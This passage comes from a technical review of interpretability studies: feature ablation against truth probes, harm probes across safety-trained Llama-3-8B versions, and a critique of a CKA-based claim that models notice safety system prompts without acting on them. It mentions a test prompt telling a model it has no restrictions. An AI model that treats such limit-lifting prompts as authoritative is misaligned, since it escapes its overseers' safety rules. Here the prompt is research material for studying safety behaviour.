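They used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. Feature *i* has a strength *f<sub>i</sub>*, which varies from prompt to prompt, and a fixed direction *d<sub>i</sub>*. As noted earlier, few features ranked high both for the alignment of *d<sub>i</sub>* with the probe and for the sensitivity of the model's answer to a small change in *f<sub>i</sub>*. Tiwari and colleagues called those few features shared, and those near the top of the probe's ranking alone probe-only. They removed a set of features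 *S* by subtracting its contribution,

*h*′ = *h* − Σ<sub>*i*∈*S*</sub> *f<sub>i</sub>d<sub>i</sub>*,

and counted how often the model's answer flipped. The table compares sets of equal size.

| Features removed | Main experiment | Average over five samples | Held-out statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | up to 26.9% | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| Probe-only | 6.1% | 5.9% | 8.5% |
| Random | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

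The 26.9% comes from removing 54 shared features. The other two columns use sets of 23 and 28 features, and the gap between shared and probe-only features is much smaller there. On the held-out statements, removing shared features flipped answers only about 1.4 times as often as removing probe-only ones.

The random control is weaker than it looks because most features in a sparse autoencoder have a strength of zero on any given prompt, so subtracting a random set usually removes very little. The sets match in the number of features but not in the size of the change. Removing the 16 features most aligned with the probe took away 13.9% of the activation's length and flipped 6.1% of answers, while removing 16 shared features took away 5.7% and flipped 12.1%. This comparison handles the objection better because the larger change flipped fewer answers.

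Tiwari and colleagues also ablated the probe's whole direction, which flipped 18.1% of answers. The direction therefore has a causal effect in this model, but it would be a mistake to identify the important features from its weights alone. Ablating 16 features chosen for both their alignment with the probe and their strength on actual prompts, without using the ranking based on the model's output, flipped 17.6%. Probes may therefore help find causal features if researchers also consider how strongly each feature is present.

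The flips are less certain evidence about truth. In a sample of 800 statements, the model answered "True" to 710 before any ablation, so it was not consistently answering incorrectly. Removing the shared features flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. Tiwari and colleagues interpret this as the loss of evidence for truth. But removing features that favoured the word "True" regardless of the statement would produce the same pattern. Breaking down the flips by whether each statement was true would help to distinguish these explanations.

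Flips peaked at 31% when 96 shared features were removed, then fell to 10% at 126 because the last ones pushed the answer in the opposite direction. A small total effect can therefore result from strong effects that cancel out. The experiment covers one model, one layer and one autoencoder, so the exact percentages may not hold for others.

### Equally separable prompts, different answers

Probe scores can also stay the same while behaviour changes. Zhang and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B before safety training with two trained versions. One learned fixed refusals, and the other learned to explain why each request was harmful. They fitted probes at the last prompt token to distinguish 300 harmful AdvBench requests from 300 harmless Alpaca instructions. They also used Llama Guard 3 to judge each version's answers to AdvBench.

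| Version | Probe accuracy | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | about 99.7% | 92.5% |
| Trained on fixed refusals | about 99.7% | 44.6% |
| Trained on explanations | about 99.7% | 35.6% |

The probe's accuracy was the same at an early, a middle and the final layer, so we can't use it to judge which version is safer. The untrained version might detect harm and answer anyway, in which case safety training mainly changed what the model does with the information. Or the probes might only distinguish the two collections, and Wang and colleagues found that word counts can do that almost as well. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this confound and do not claim to have found a detector for harm.

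The comparison is also insensitive. A score of 99.7% on 600 prompts leaves about two errors, so it could hardly rise even if safety training made harm easier to decode. A harder test would use harmful and harmless requests with similar wording. To predict which requests each version answers, a researcher would need labels for the outcome. Luo and colleagues showed that outcome labels can turn a reversed ranking into an accurate one.

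### "Seen" but not "acted upon"

*The System Prompt Illusion* claims that a model detects a safety prompt but does not deeply act on it. Usama and Chang tested 17 models with system prompts that included safety rules, personas such as a Shakespearean actor, and instructions about the format of the answer. In the 14 smaller models, a linear probe identified the category of prompt with an average accuracy of 97.8%.

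The claim that models do not act on safety prompts rests on a similarity measure called centred kernel alignment, or CKA. For one query, let *X* be a table of activations at a layer without a system prompt, with one row per token, and let *Y* be the table with a system prompt. After subtracting each column's average,

CKA = ‖*Y*<sup>T</sup>*X*‖² / (‖*X*<sup>T</sup>*X*‖ ‖*Y*<sup>T</sup>*Y*‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. CKA compares the pattern of similarities among tokens in one run with the pattern in the other. It is 1 if the patterns match, even if the activations themselves have rotated or all grown by the same factor.

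Usama and Chang averaged CKA over 100 queries and counted a layer as changed if the average was below 0.95. Persona prompts changed 50.3% of layers, format prompts 44.5%, safety prompts 7.3%, and minimal prompts such as "You are an AI" 4.9%. The difference between safety and minimal prompts was not statistically significant. CKA for repeated measurements under the same prompt averaged 0.997, with a standard deviation of 0.003. The 0.95 threshold is about 16 standard deviations below that average (the paper says 300), so a layer could change by far more than the noise and still count as unchanged.

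Adding one vector to a model's activations throughout a prompt is a standard way to steer it to refuse, but CKA can miss this kind of change. If a safety prompt adds the same vector to every token's activation, subtracting the column averages removes that vector, and CKA is exactly 1 however long the vector is.

A change at a single token can be almost as hard to detect. Suppose a query has four tokens and each activation has two numbers. Without a safety prompt, the first numbers are 10, −10, 10 and −10, and the second numbers are all 0. The safety prompt raises the last token's second number to 3 and changes nothing else. CKA between the two sets of activations is then about 0.9999. But if a later layer triggers a refusal when that number exceeds 1.5, the safety prompt changes the answer to a refusal.

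The paper's own mathematics supports this concern. For a change *E* in the centred activations, it shows that

1 − CKA ≤ 2‖*E*‖² / ‖*X*<sup>T</sup>*X*‖ + smaller terms.

The largest possible effect of a small change on CKA depends on the square of that change, so halving the change reduces the effect to about a quarter. Linear probes don't have this limitation. Usama and Chang trained theirs on the difference between activations with and without a system prompt, which removes most of the variation between queries and makes even a small, consistent shift easy to detect. We would therefore expect a small shift to produce both high probe accuracy and a CKA near 1, whether or not the model uses it.

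The probe's accuracy is weaker evidence for a "safety" category than it appears. The study used only 19 prompts besides the empty one, and each appeared with all 100 queries. The paper does not say whether the cross-validation kept all examples of a prompt in the same fold. If it did not, the probe could learn to recognise individual prompts and their categories. The safety category also included a prompt telling the model that it had no restrictions.

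The permissive prompt's effect on CKA varied across layers in almost the same way as that of the restrictive prompts, with an average correlation of 0.997. The paper infers that both kinds of prompt use identical pathways. But for small changes, CKA depends on the square of the change, so a shift towards refusal and an equal shift away from it have nearly the same effect on CKA. The correlation could therefore be this high even if the prompts had opposite effects at the same layers.

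The choice of queries is a separate problem. They covered facts, reasoning and creative writing, so a safety instruction was irrelevant to most of them, whereas a persona applies to every answer. Even a model that perfectly followed a rule against helping with violence should show little change when asked for the capital of France. Zheng and colleagues, who did include harmful questions, found the shift towards refusal described earlier.

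Usama and Chang used an intervention to support their interpretation. They replaced activations at the five layers with the lowest CKA, and separately at the five with the highest, with activations from runs without a system prompt. In 16 of 17 models, replacing the more changed (low-CKA) layers had a larger effect on the output. Some of this difference is expected, since replacing an activation with a nearly identical one should have little effect. More importantly, they tested ten programming requests and scored the share of output lines that looked like code. The results show that these layers affect whether an answer contains code, but the test didn't measure refusals or any other safety outcome.

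A direct test would run the models on harmful requests with and without a safety prompt and select the requests they refuse only with the prompt. Researchers could then remove the prompt's effect on the activations one layer at a time and count how many refusals disappear. If removing the shift at a layer with a CKA of 0.99 made a model comply again, the safety prompt would be causing refusals through a change that barely lowers CKA.
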